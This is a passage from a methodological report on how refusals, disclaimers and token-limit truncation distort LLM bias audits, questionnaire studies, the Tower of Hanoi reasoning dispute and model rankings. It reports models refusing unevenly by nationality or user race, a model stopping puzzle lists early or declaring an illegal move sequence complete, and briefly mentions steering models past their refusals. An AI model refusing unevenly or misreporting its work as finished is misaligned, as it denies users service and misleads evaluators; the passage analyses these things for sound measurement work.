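| Bias-Lexicon | 1.6%, 3.3% | 2.16, 1.95 | 0.98, 0.81 |
| HurtLex | 100%, 100% | 0.79, 1.18 | 0.92, 1.50 |
| Llama judge | 14.3%, 8.8% | 2.38, 2.03 | 6.19, 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 1.6%, 0% | 4.96, 3.78 | undefined |

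The Mistral judge flagged no response to an action prompt, so it has no ratio for those prompts. Toxic-bert flagged none of the refusals. The two Gemma judges flagged most responses of every kind, which kept their ratios near 1 throughout.

The Mistral judge's results on attitude prompts show how adding refusals lowers the ratio between two groups' bias rates. The counts given here are the only ones that fit the published figures. The judge flagged 34 of the 137 answers about North Koreans as biased (24.8%) and 8 of the 160 about Americans (5.0%). Adding 43 North Korean and 20 American refusals brings each group to 180 responses. The judge flagged none of the added North Korean refusals and one of the American ones, so the North Korean rate falls to 18.9% (34/180) and the American rate stays at 5.0% (9/180).

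The same thing happens with any instrument that flags no refusals:

ratio with refusals = ratio among answers × (share of North Korean prompts answered / share of American prompts answered)

The last factor is below 1 whenever the models refuse North Korean prompts more often, so a model appears less biased as its refusals become more unequal. For the action prompts the factor is 122/147, or 0.83, which accounts for the fall in Bias-Lexicon's ratio from 0.98 to 0.81. The two models that never refused reduce the effect. For Llama alone, the factor would be 17/40 (0.43) for attitude prompts and 2/27 (0.07) for action prompts.

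These lower ratios accurately measure how much biased text the models produce, since a polite refusal adds none. But they are misleading as a measure of equal treatment, because every refusal counts as fair treatment of the person in the prompt.

The Llama judge sometimes treated a refusal as a harm. It flagged 17 of the 154 refusals, and in 10 of those cases its explanation described the refusal itself as unequal service. But it gave the same explanation for refusals of American prompts. It was given one response at a time, so it could not detect which group the model refused more often.

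Kashif and colleagues do not expect a better judge to solve this, because the disparity is a difference between two sets of responses and does not exist in any single response. That is slightly too strong, since a judge that flagged every refusal would raise the North Korean rate more than the American one, and the totals would reflect some of the gap. But those totals would mix refusals with biased answers. Comparing the refusal counts directly, 43 against 20, is simpler and clearer.

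HurtLex did this by accident, because its software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and its dictionary contains "can", so every refusal matched. Because the score is adjusted for length, short refusals scored highly. Removing that entry lowers the ratios with refusals included from 1.18 to 0.77 and from 1.50 to 0.97. A researcher who saw only the original ratios might have concluded that HurtLex could detect discriminatory refusals, but HurtLex would probably have missed the same refusals if Llama had written "I'm unable to help".

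### Finding refusals by their wording

The filter's first version missed 20 of the 91 refusals to action prompts because it searched for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe ('), and Llama had used a curved one (’) in these responses. The two characters have different codes, so the search found no match. A response that said only "I can't assist with that request" would have triggered the 50-character rule, so these 20 were presumably longer.

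All 20 missed refusals were responses to North Korean prompts. Without them, the count of North Korean refusals drops from 58 to 38 while the American count stays at 33, and the ratio falls from 1.76 to 1.15. The first version caught 78% of the refusals overall, but because it caught all of the American ones and only two-thirds of the North Korean ones, it hid four-fifths of the gap between the groups. The missed refusals would also have gone to the scoring instruments as ordinary answers, and most instruments would have rated them unbiased.

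Like missing answers, detection errors distort a comparison most when their rate differs between the groups. Here the model's choice of apostrophe depended on the nationality in the prompt, which would have been hard to predict. Converting all apostrophes to one form fixes this fault, but the only general protection is to read samples of both the caught and the uncaught responses in each group.

The filter also matched some answers that were not refusals. Four of its 67 matches among the attitude prompts were long, substantive answers with a phrase such as "I cannot" in the middle. All four were about North Koreans, and two came from Llama. Counting the two Llama answers as refusals would have raised the ratio from 2.15 to 2.25.

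Counting the refusals a filter misses takes care, because they are mixed in with the many responses it passed. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), a study of how a user's identity affects a model's answers, searched for 13 phrases and then had two reviewers check 504 responses by hand. The reviewers found no false matches and only two or three missed refusals, for an average recall (the share of true refusals caught) of 98.5%.

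That figure is probably too high for the full data. To include many refusals, a third of the sample was drawn from responses the filter had flagged. Another third came from Qwen 3, for which the filter had flagged nothing. The remaining 168 were unflagged responses from Gemma 3, the model that did refuse. If all the missed refusals came from Gemma, about 1.5% of its unflagged responses were refusals. At that rate, the filter would have missed about 170 refusals among Gemma's 11,463 unflagged responses and caught 1,743, a recall of roughly 91%. A balanced sample finds both kinds of error efficiently, but researchers need to weight the results to match the full data before they report recall.

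### Disclaimers and requests for clarification

Some responses are partly an answer and partly a refusal. In the attitude data, 36 responses that Kashif and colleagues scored as answers began with a disclaimer about being an AI. These were more common in answers about Americans (28 of 160) than in answers about North Koreans (8 of 137), the reverse of the pattern for refusals. Llama wrote 25 of them, 18 about Americans and 7 about North Koreans. If these had been counted as refusals, Llama's refusal totals would have been 50 of 60 for North Koreans and 38 of 60 for Americans, and the ratio between them would have fallen from 2.15 to 1.32. Kashif and colleagues recommend a separate category for responses that disclaim and then answer.

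The definition mattered even more in the identity study. Haq and Saldías gave the models the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences, such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion", and asked for a one-sentence response. In some conditions the user introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Gemma often replied by asking for the full prompt. The researchers classified these replies as soft refusals, because the user did not get the sentence he asked for. Hard refusals were outright statements that the model could not or would not answer.

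| Identity stated by the user | Soft refusals | Hard refusals | Total share of 2,201 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| White | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| Singaporean | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |
| None | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |

Gemma's 13,206 responses, including those to prompts written in dialect, contained 38 hard refusals, so an auditor who counted only hard refusals would have concluded that Gemma rarely refuses. The auditor would also have found more refusals for the White user (15) than for the Black user (7), although that difference could be chance. When soft refusals are included, the Black user was refused more often, by eight percentage points, which is too large a gap to be chance.

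Asking for the full prompt may not be a refusal, since the prompt was an unfinished sentence. Haq and Saldías argue that real confusion would not depend on the user's race. They found 706 sentence beginnings that Gemma completed in some conditions but not in others. The three introductions differ by a single word, so comparing them gives good evidence that the stated identity changes how often Gemma asks for the full prompt. This comparison doesn't establish the researchers' suggestion that a safety mechanism is responsible. The comparison with the control prompt, which states no identity, is weaker evidence because the introductions also add the words "I need help with this".

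Requests for clarification and refusals also affect users differently. A user asked for clarification can supply the missing text and may then get an answer, while a user who is refused may have no way to get one. Reporting separate counts lets readers decide whether to combine them.

### Reporting two rates for each group

Kashif and colleagues recommend that an audit report the refusal rate for each group alongside the bias measured among completed answers. They also want audits to state how many responses a filter removed, since readers otherwise can't tell the denominator of a bias rate. Reporting refusal rates requires no new tools, as many safety benchmarks already count refusals.

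The second figure is a complete-case analysis, so it still depends on which prompts the model answered. Llama answered only two of the 60 North Korean action prompts. However those two answers are scored, the worst-case bounds on the share of biased answers are 97 percentage points apart. An audit should therefore give the number of completed answers next to each bias score, and should probably give no score in a case like this.

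Haq and Saldías acknowledge a similar problem, which they call survivorship bias. They measured tone only in completed sentences, and Gemma completed 71% of sentences for the Black user who stated his identity but over 99% when the instructions were in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. They report that answers to prompts in dialect were more negative. This could be partly because Gemma completed the more controversial sentences only when the prompt was in dialect. They compared each answer with the original Wikipedia text and adjusted for the prompt, which reduces the risk of this bias but can't remove it, because the answers missing for a given prompt might have differed in tone from those Gemma gave.

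Another approach is to recover the missing answers by steering the model past its refusals and scoring what it says, as Himelstein and colleagues (2026) do in work described by Kashif and colleagues. Like running Fable 5 without its classifiers, this measures what the model would say if it didn't refuse, but leaves out the refusals that users encounter.

All the refusals in the audit by Kashif and colleagues came from a compressed version of one small model, so the study can't show how common such disparities are or whether the largest models have them. The researchers cite two other studies that found uneven refusals in the same Llama model. North Korea is also an unusual test case, because Llama may have refused due to the country's association with international sanctions rather than prejudice against its people. Only one person checked the refusals by hand. These limits don't affect the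 arithmetic of adding refusals to a bias score, which applies to any instrument that rates refusals as unbiased.

### Refusals in questionnaires

When a model refuses one item on a questionnaire, researchers can lose more than that answer, because the score combines many items. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, tested whether assigning a personality to a model makes it less biased. As a baseline, they had Llama 3.1 8B, the same model as in the bias audit, fill in a 100-item personality questionnaire 15 times with no assigned personality. It refused 37 of the 1,500 items. They left these answers as missing rather than estimating them. They calculated a trait score only if at least 14 of its 16 items had valid answers, and discarded the whole questionnaire if any of the six traits had fewer.

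The rule is clear, and the researchers set it in advance, but it turned a 2.5% loss of answers into a loss of five questionnaires out of 15. Llama refused nothing when told to act as someone with a high level of a trait, so the researchers compared complete sets of questionnaires with a baseline that was missing a third of its own. If the discarded questionnaires had different trait scores from the rest, some of the apparent effect of the assigned personality would come from the rule. Recalculating the baseline with a more lenient threshold would show how much this matters.

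Another option is to drop a question for every model if any model never answers it. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten models' answers to the European Social Survey with those of about 50,000 people in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They asked each model each question 20 times and took its most common answer. Refusals and invalid answers ranged from 0.8% of calls for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. For their main comparison, they kept only the questions that every model had answered at least once. This excluded eight questions, mostly about controversial topics or particular institutions. Four of these were among the questions that the human respondents had most often left unanswered.

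Dropping the same questions for every model makes the comparison fairer. On the full list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is scored on 46 questions and DeepSeek on 53. The scores measure agreement with the human respondents on a scale from 0 to 1. On the shared questions, the scores of the five models that had answered everything fell by 0.009 to 0.030. Sonnet 4.5 had already skipped most of the excluded questions, and its score rose by 0.004. GPT-5.2 moved from ninth place to seventh. These changes are small, and Wightman and colleagues publish both sets of scores. But one model's refusals can remove a question for all ten, and the shared scores measure agreement only on the less contentious questions.

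The rule also hides repeated refusals. If a model declined a question 19 times and answered once, that one answer could count as its position. Even on the shared questions, 11.8% of Opus 4.7's calls produced no usable answer. A refusal rate for each question would show which positions are based on only a few answers.

Refusal rates can also change between runs of the same questionnaire. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models in 23 configurations, using 1,353,104 calls. Huang recorded refusals as a separate outcome and never as a moral position. Refusals made up 4.3% of the calls, nearly all on two versions of a dilemma about a vet, so Huang left both versions out of the main analysis for every model. Huang also checked whether the configurations with the most unusable answers showed the largest yes-no biases, and they did not.

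Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing the vet dilemma between June and August 2026, although its identifier had not changed. Huang could not tell which part of the service was responsible, though Anthropic says that it keeps the weights behind an identifier fixed. The refusals also depended on the thinking setting. In August, with thinking off or set to low effort, Sonnet 4.6 refused between 471 and 479 of the calls that asked it to rate the vet dilemma. With a manual budget for thinking tokens, it refused none of 480. Huang collected these results in the same period, so the date does not explain the difference. Long reasoning does not explain it either, because the model typically used about seven thinking tokens under that budget. Huang advises researchers to record the collection date and to repeat some matched calls before they combine data from different times.

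Two further results from the same study show why a refusal flag needs checking. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 118 of the 121 flagged responses discussed the dilemma but declined to rate it on a numerical scale. These are closer to unscored answers than to refusals of the topic. In another part of the study, Claude Opus and a GPT model classified the decisions that other models gave in free text. Claude Opus refused to classify 294 answers about the vet dilemma. The GPT model classified 291 of those same answers as favouring breaking a moral rule for the greater good. If Huang had used only Claude Opus as the grader and dropped the answers it refused to classify, almost all the lost answers would have been ones that favoured breaking the rule.

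## The Tower of Hanoi dispute: failed reasoning or an output limit

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple reported that leading reasoning models stopped solving simple puzzles once the puzzles grew large enough. Critics replied that the correct answers were too long for the models to write out. The scores could not settle the argument, because a model scored zero whether it ran out of tokens, gave up or made a mistake. The scores also don't show what current models can do, since the models tested date from early 2025.

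### The experiment

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) because they could raise the difficulty in steps and check every move with a program. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, OpenAI's o3-mini, and a smaller model derived from R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per response, including their reasoning. The researchers report analysing 25 responses per model at each puzzle size.

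The prompt required the complete list of moves, each written as three numbers: the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. A simulator then ran through the list. A response was correct only if every move was legal and the disks ended up in the right place, though the solution did not have to be the shortest. A list with one illegal move in 255 therefore scored the same as an empty response.

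The reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its 8-disk attempts and almost none at 9 disks. Giving the models the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference. The models also began to reason for less time near the point where their accuracy collapsed, which Shojaee and colleagues took as a sign of a fundamental limit.

It is unclear how many responses each accuracy rate is based on. Before scoring, the researchers filtered out responses that did not follow the requested format, which included a list of moves, but their description of the filter doesn't state how many they removed. With 25 responses, every rate would be a multiple of 4%, so R1's 18.2% must be based on a different number; 4 correct out of 22 would fit. The filter may have removed responses that ran out of tokens before the list began, in which case those responses would have been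 left out of the sample instead of scored as zero.

### The comment and its revision

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the collapse came from the design of the experiment. Claude Opus did most of the writing. The first version listed it as an author, but the preprint server's rules do not allow this, so Lawsen removed its name.

According to the first version, the Tower of Hanoi tests "systematically exceed" the models' output limits. This assumed that a model writes out all its moves so far after every move. At 10 tokens per move, M moves would take 10(1 + 2 + … + M), or 5M(M + 1), tokens. Six disks would need about 20,000 tokens and seven about 81,000, so the models would reach the limit almost exactly where they began to fail. But R1 sometimes solved the 8-disk puzzle, which by this formula would have taken 326,400 tokens, five times its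 allowance.

Readers pointed out that the models usually write the full list only once. In the revised version, Lawsen therefore estimates the output at 10(2^N − 1) tokens and says only that the tests "risk exceeding" the limits. He acknowledges that most models failed before 9 disks, well short of the limit, and suggests that they chose to stop. His evidence is a Twitter user's rerun of the puzzle, in which the model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

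Lawsen still concluded that the failures reflect limits on length, but his argument for this had changed. A hard limit cuts off every answer long enough to reach it, at a point anyone can calculate. A model's decision to stop may vary between runs, so one quoted response shows only that it can happen, and researchers have to count how often it does.

Lawsen also asked four models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for a reliable rate. The result suggests that the models knew the method, but it does not show that they could carry it out step by step for hundreds of moves, as the Apple test required. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant the comment as a joke and that it contained many errors. The comment's revised arithmetic is still worth checking because it counts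 against the original objection.

### How many disks fit

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list, at 10 per move | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

The list stops fitting at 13 disks. The figure of 10 tokens per move is an estimate. Lawsen checked it with OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but other companies' models split text differently. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, assume 8 tokens per move, which puts the 13-disk list at 65,528 tokens, just over the limit. At 7 tokens per move it would fit. For 8 disks the estimate hardly matters, because each move would have to take about 250 tokens to reach the limit.

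Khan and colleagues estimated that the reasoning takes 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for moderately complex puzzles, which would still leave room for a 12-disk list. However, the prompt also required the models to include the complete list whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. Writing the list once in the reasoning and again in the final answer would take about 41,000 tokens for 11 disks and 82,000 for 12. A model that followed this instruction could therefore run out of tokens at 12 disks, or earlier if it wrote several drafts. At 8 disks, it would have enough tokens to write the list 25 times.

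Khan and colleagues say that an output limit at 13 disks matches the reported failures, but the models had already failed by 9 disks. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, calls the token-limit objection a "partial truth" for the same reason. He agrees that a 12-disk answer would be too long for some models and that the Apple team should have addressed this, but he says an 8-disk answer would fit.

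Shojaee and colleagues later removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. At 10 tokens per move, solutions to these puzzles would exceed the output limit, so every model would have scored zero whatever its ability. The worst-case bounds on a model's success rate without the limit are therefore 0% and 100%. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, the researchers keep their main conclusion and report that the models mostly stayed well below their length limits, which is hard to reconcile with widespread truncation.

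### Three ways to score zero

A response that isn't truncated can still score zero because the model ended the list early with tokens left. This is closest to a written refusal, because the model leaves part of the task undone. A response can also be finished but wrong. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model, made an illegal move at step 23 of the 7-disk puzzle, carried on, and stated at step 63 that all the disks were in place, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

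| | Stop reason | Output tokens | List of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | "max_tokens" or equivalent | At the limit | Breaks off, or never starts |
| Stopped voluntarily | Natural end | Below the limit | Legal but unfinished, often with a remark about length |
| Finished but wrong | Natural end | Below the limit | Contains an illegal move or ends in the wrong position, but the model presents it as complete |

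The stop reason identifies truncation, but separating the other two outcomes requires the text, the number of moves and the simulator's verdict on each move. Some responses fit more than one row. If a list contains an illegal move at step 40 and hits the token limit at step 6,000, the log should record both facts, because the list would still be wrong with a higher limit. A model might also decide that the full list is too long and submit one it has not worked out. In the log, that response would look like an ordinary mistake unless the reasoning showed the decision.

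If a study measures whether the model delivers the complete list of moves on request, a voluntary stop is a failure. If the study measures whether the model could have produced the list, the unwritten moves are missing data. They are probably not missing at random, because a model may be more likely to stop when it is tracking the disks' positions less accurately.

Shojaee and colleagues' best evidence against the length objection is the position of the first wrong move. For 8 disks it typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and for 10 disks around move 100 of 1,023. Truncation at 64,000 tokens would not produce illegal moves so early. But the researchers don't explain how the simulator treated a correct but incomplete list. If it recorded the first missing move as the first failure, a model that voluntarily stopped after 40 moves would appear to have erred at move 41. They did record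 the type of each failure, so a count by type could show whether this happened.

### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

Some of the zeros in River Crossing, another of the four puzzles, came from puzzles that had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. According to Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a boat with four or more seats can get any number of pairs across, but a smaller boat with k seats can get at most 2k − 1 pairs across. The Apple team used three seats for every puzzle with more than three pairs, so those with six or more pairs were impossible.

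The simulator could only fail these responses. A model that correctly said no solution existed either scored zero or had its response filtered out for lacking a list of moves. No answer is missing in the statistical sense, because every possible list would fail. The items cannot measure ability, so researchers should remove them from the denominator for every model.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles, explaining that puzzles with six or more pairs need a four-seat boat, which changes the structure of the problem. They also noted that most models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves. This fairly defends the main finding, because the impossible puzzles only extended a run of zero scores that had begun with smaller puzzles.

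When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, it reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It also had little trouble with two-seat boats, although most of the Apple team's models had failed with these at three pairs. The hardest puzzle for it was five pairs with a three-seat boat. The early failures therefore seem to reflect the particular models more than a general limit on reasoning.

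A grader should check any claim that a puzzle is impossible. Khan and colleagues found that o4-mini, without tools, sometimes declared solvable River Crossing puzzles "logically impossible". A researcher should run a solver on every puzzle before the study and store the result with the question, so that the grader can compare claims against it.

### Tests with shorter answers

If long answers caused the collapse, breaking the task into short requests should prevent it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached in the previous one. They ran 10 trials at each size from 3 to 10 disks, and the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks up. They concluded that output limits were not the whole explanation.

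*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) checked for truncation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were given up to 8 disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens, less than half the original allowance. No response hit the limit, yet accuracy still collapsed. In a second test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 made one move at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. They failed at fewer disks than before, often because they got stuck in loops. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact number of disks at which each model failed is uncertain, but the absence of truncation is strong evidence that the original collapse had another cause.

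The all-or-nothing score may explain why the collapse looked so sudden. Suppose a model has a 99.33% chance of getting each move right, independently of the others. It would solve 43% of 7-disk puzzles (0.9933^127), 18% of 8-disk puzzles and 3% of 9-disk puzzles, even though its accuracy per move stayed the same. Khan and colleagues criticised the Apple team for not comparing its results with such a baseline.

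*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers asked models for the first part of a 10-disk solution, with the disks randomly relabelled so that a memorised answer would not help. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell roughly as it would if small random errors were accumulating, and the researchers concluded that reasoning had not failed. Shojaee and colleagues had found that R1 still collapsed when they turned off random sampling of tokens, which rules out sampling as the main cause, but a model can make small errors without it.

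According to both accounts, most failed answers were complete but wrong. Whether this counts as a failure of reasoning depends partly on whether reasoning includes carrying out a known method without mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) makes the question easier to test by giving models the optimal strategy and requiring them to write the resulting position after every move. A grader can then tell whether the model chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks.

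A system built from language models later got past the collapse at 8 disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) describes how the system split the puzzle into very small steps and completed the 20-disk version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

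## Model rankings under different token limits

On the Tower of Hanoi, most of the failed answers would have fitted within the output limit. Many evaluations set far lower limits, and the choice of limit can then change which model ranks first. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested this in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* by giving four models the same questions under seven limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens.

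The models were LLaMA-3 8B, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen-3 32B and LLaMA-3.3 70B (8B means 8 billion parameters). The questions were the 1,319 grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 and the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. The models gave 56,476 answers in total. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so each model always picked its most likely next token, and scored every truncated answer as wrong.

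| Leading model at each limit | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2%* | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% |
| MATH-500 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 21.3% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 49.4% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8%* |
| GPQA Diamond | LLaMA-3 8B, 7.1%* | LLaMA-3 8B, 21.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0%* |

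An asterisk marks a lead over the second-place model that could be due to chance. The leader changed with the token limit on every benchmark, but only some of the changes are well supported. On GSM8K, LLaMA-3.3 70B was 14 points ahead of GPT-OSS at 256 tokens and clearly behind it at 1,024. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS finished less than four points ahead, a lead that could be due to chance.

At a limit of 512 tokens, the GPQA ranking mostly reflects which model reaches an answer soonest. The smallest model came first with 21.2%, but random guessing among the four options on each question would have scored about 25%, more than any of the four models.

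On GPQA, even a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off 59.7% of the answers from Qwen-3, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. The same limit cut off 0.5% of the answers from LLaMA-3.3 70B.

### Three ways to count truncated answers

Guedes de Souza and Panisson analysed their results in three ways. One scored all items and counted truncated answers as wrong, so that every model was scored on the same questions. However, a low score under this method may reflect either wrong answers or answers that exceeded the token limit.

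Scoring only the answers that each model finished is a complete-case analysis. It tends to overstate accuracy, because a model usually finishes the questions that are easy for it. It also compares models on different questions. Qwen-3's score would cover only the 80 or so GPQA questions it finished, while LLaMA-3.3 70B's would cover nearly all 198.

The remaining option is to score only the questions that all four models finished. The models are then compared on the same questions, but the wordiest model largely determines which ones. At 4,096 tokens, the four models had 71 finished GPQA questions in common, and these were easy ones. GPT-OSS got 86% of them right but scored 51% on the whole benchmark, so it must have got only about 31% of the other 127 right. At lower limits, the shared set can shrink to almost nothing, and the researchers treat any result from fewer than 30 questions as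 unreliable.

On GPQA, Qwen-3 got 46 of the 71 shared questions right, or 65%, but it finished only about nine others, so its score on all items must lie between 23% and 28%, roughly the level of guessing. The worst-case bounds on its score without a token limit are 23% and 87%. GPT-OSS and LLaMA-3.3 70B scored about 50%, well inside that range, so we can't tell from the all-items scores whether Qwen-3 is better or worse than they are at graduate-level science.

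The shared questions do give some evidence here. Questions were excluded mostly because Qwen-3 ran long, which should have favoured Qwen-3, but GPT-OSS still beat it by 21 points on those that remained. On GSM8K the choice of analysis hardly matters, because the models shared 1,264 of the 1,319 questions. GPT-OSS led Qwen-3 by about three points on both the shared questions and the full set.

The two analyses rank the models differently on MATH-500. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS led on all items with about 71%, and LLaMA-3.3 70B came second with 67.1%, so Qwen-3 scored at most 67.1%. On the shared finished questions, Qwen-3 led with 86.7%. Both results can be true if the limit cut off many of Qwen-3's answers. If Qwen-3 was 86.7% accurate on everything it finished, it must have left at least about 23% of the benchmark unfinished.

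Guedes de Souza and Panisson conclude that GPT-OSS led on all items because it completed more answers, not because it reasoned better. That is likely part of the explanation, but Qwen-3's lead on the shared questions doesn't show that Qwen-3 reasons better. Qwen-3 could answer those questions briefly, and it may have had more trouble with the ones it left unfinished. The paper also doesn't report GPT-OSS's score on the shared questions or how many there were, so readers can't tell whether the lead was large or could be due to chance.

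### The truncation identity

A short formula connects the all-items score with the finished-only score. Let r be the truncation rate, a the accuracy of the finished answers and b the accuracy of the truncated ones. Then

accuracy = (1 − r)a + rb

The formula is a weighted average and holds for any run. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) use it in *The Coupling Tax* to explain why a model can do worse when it reasons at length. They tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K in its two modes, one that writes out its reasoning before the answer and one that answers more directly. In both modes, a single token limit covered all of the model's output.

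With a 512-token limit, the reasoning mode finished 37.4% of its answers and got 99.0% of those right. Of the truncated answers, 31.8% counted as right. The formula gives an overall accuracy of 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8%, or 56.9%. The direct mode, which finished nearly every answer, scored 93.1%.

If the grader found no marked final answer, it took the last number in the text, so a truncated answer could count as right. The value of b therefore depends on the grader as well as the model. For the same model outputs, marking every truncated answer wrong would have given 37.0%, and dropping those answers would have given 99.0%.

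With a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning mode finished only 1.4% of its answers, all of them correct, but scored 18.0%. The other 16.6 points came from numbers that the grader found in unfinished reasoning. Some of these may have been answers the model had already worked out, and others may have been intermediate results that happened to match the correct answer.

The formula also gives the truncation rate at which the ranking reverses. If a and b stay at 99.0% and 31.8%, the reasoning mode beats the direct mode's 93.1% only when r is below (99.0 − 93.1)/(99.0 − 31.8), or about 9%. In practice, the reasoning mode matched the direct mode at a limit of 2,048 tokens.

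A token limit can lower the scores of larger models more, because they may reason at greater length. At 512 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B in reasoning mode finished 0.7% of its answers and scored 18.4%, compared with 56.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model. In direct mode, the larger model scored slightly higher than the smaller one, at 95.5%. A researcher who tested only the reasoning modes at this limit would have concluded that the smaller model was much better at school maths.

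### Truncated answers counted as unsolvable questions

Truncation can also make questions look harder than they are. Companies that run several models sometimes use a router, a program that sends each question to the cheapest model likely to answer it correctly. To estimate how well a router could perform, researchers need to know how many questions none of the models can solve. Garg and Sagtani (2026) argue in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* that faulty evaluation inflates this number.

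One study gave 51,689 questions to four Gemma 4 models of different sizes. It limited answers to 256 tokens on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and 512 on MedQA, a set of medical questions. These limits truncated 65% of MMLU answers and 57% of MedQA answers. A language model then graded each answer from 0 to 2, and a question counted as unsolvable if no model earned a 2. By that measure, 17.0% of all questions and 20.5% of MMLU questions were unsolvable.

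Garg and Sagtani used a language model to grade whether each answer was both correct and complete, so a truncated answer could lose marks even if it contained the right choice. They also used a simpler grader that looked only for the chosen letter. The largest model chose the right letter on 82.1% of MMLU questions, but the language-model grader marked only 58.3% of its answers correct and complete.

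The letter grader could read between 88% and 95% of each model's MMLU answers despite the 65% truncation rate, so it must have been able to read most of the truncated ones. Either the models often named their choice early and then ran out of tokens while explaining it, or the grader picked up letters mentioned in passing. The first explanation is more likely in most cases, because the letters were so often right.

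Garg and Sagtani did not repeat the test with higher limits, so it is unknown how much of the 20.5% comes from truncation. The MedQA results suggest that truncation was not the only cause. The limit truncated most of those answers too, yet the judge counted only 3.0% of the questions as unsolvable. It passed 88.8% of the largest model's answers, although only 83.3% had the right letter. The judge may have passed answers written in confident medical prose whether or not the choice was correct.

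Garg and Sagtani report that 17.9% of MMLU questions are unsolvable under the letter grader, but this figure is the largest model's error rate. A smaller model may have solved some of the questions the largest one got wrong, so the true share is probably lower. DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company, later solved 46.7% of the MMLU questions it was given from the supposedly unsolvable set.

### An audit that can understate the error

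A researcher can check a run by multiplying the truncation rate, r, by the difference between the pass rate of finished answers, a, and that of truncated answers, b, which gives r(a − b). If 4% of answers are truncated and the difference is 50 points, the product is two points. Truncation could have changed the score by more than this.

Rearranging the identity shows what the product measures:

a − accuracy = r(a − b)

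The audit measures the difference between the finished-only score and the reported score. This is r(a − b), where r is the fraction of answers that were truncated, a is the pass rate of the finished answers, and b is the pass rate of the truncated ones. If the truncated answers would have passed at rate c had the model finished them, the score without the limit would have been (1 − r)a + rc, so the limit lowered the score by r(c − b). The audit gives an upper bound on that loss only if the truncated answers would have passed no more often than the finished ones (c ≤ a).

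This assumption is often fair for maths, where long answers tend to come from hard questions. For the results from Nie and colleagues at 512 tokens, the audit gives a bound of 0.626 × 67.2, or 42 points. Raising the limit to 2,048 tokens improved the reasoning mode's accuracy by 36 points to about 93%, level with the direct mode. Answers truncated at the lower limit were right about 90% of the time at the higher one, compared with 99.0% for those that had finished early, so the bound held.

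The assumption can fail badly when the behaviour makes answers longer. Suppose the chemistry study from the first section makes 1,000 calls with a low token limit. Refusals are short enough to finish, but detailed instructions are often cut off. The model finishes 700 answers, 70 of them hazardous. The limit truncates the other 300, and the grader marks only 15 of these as hazardous because the rest break off before the dangerous step. The reported rate is 85/1,000, or 8.5%. With r = 0.30, a = 10% and b = 5%, the audit gives 1.5 points.

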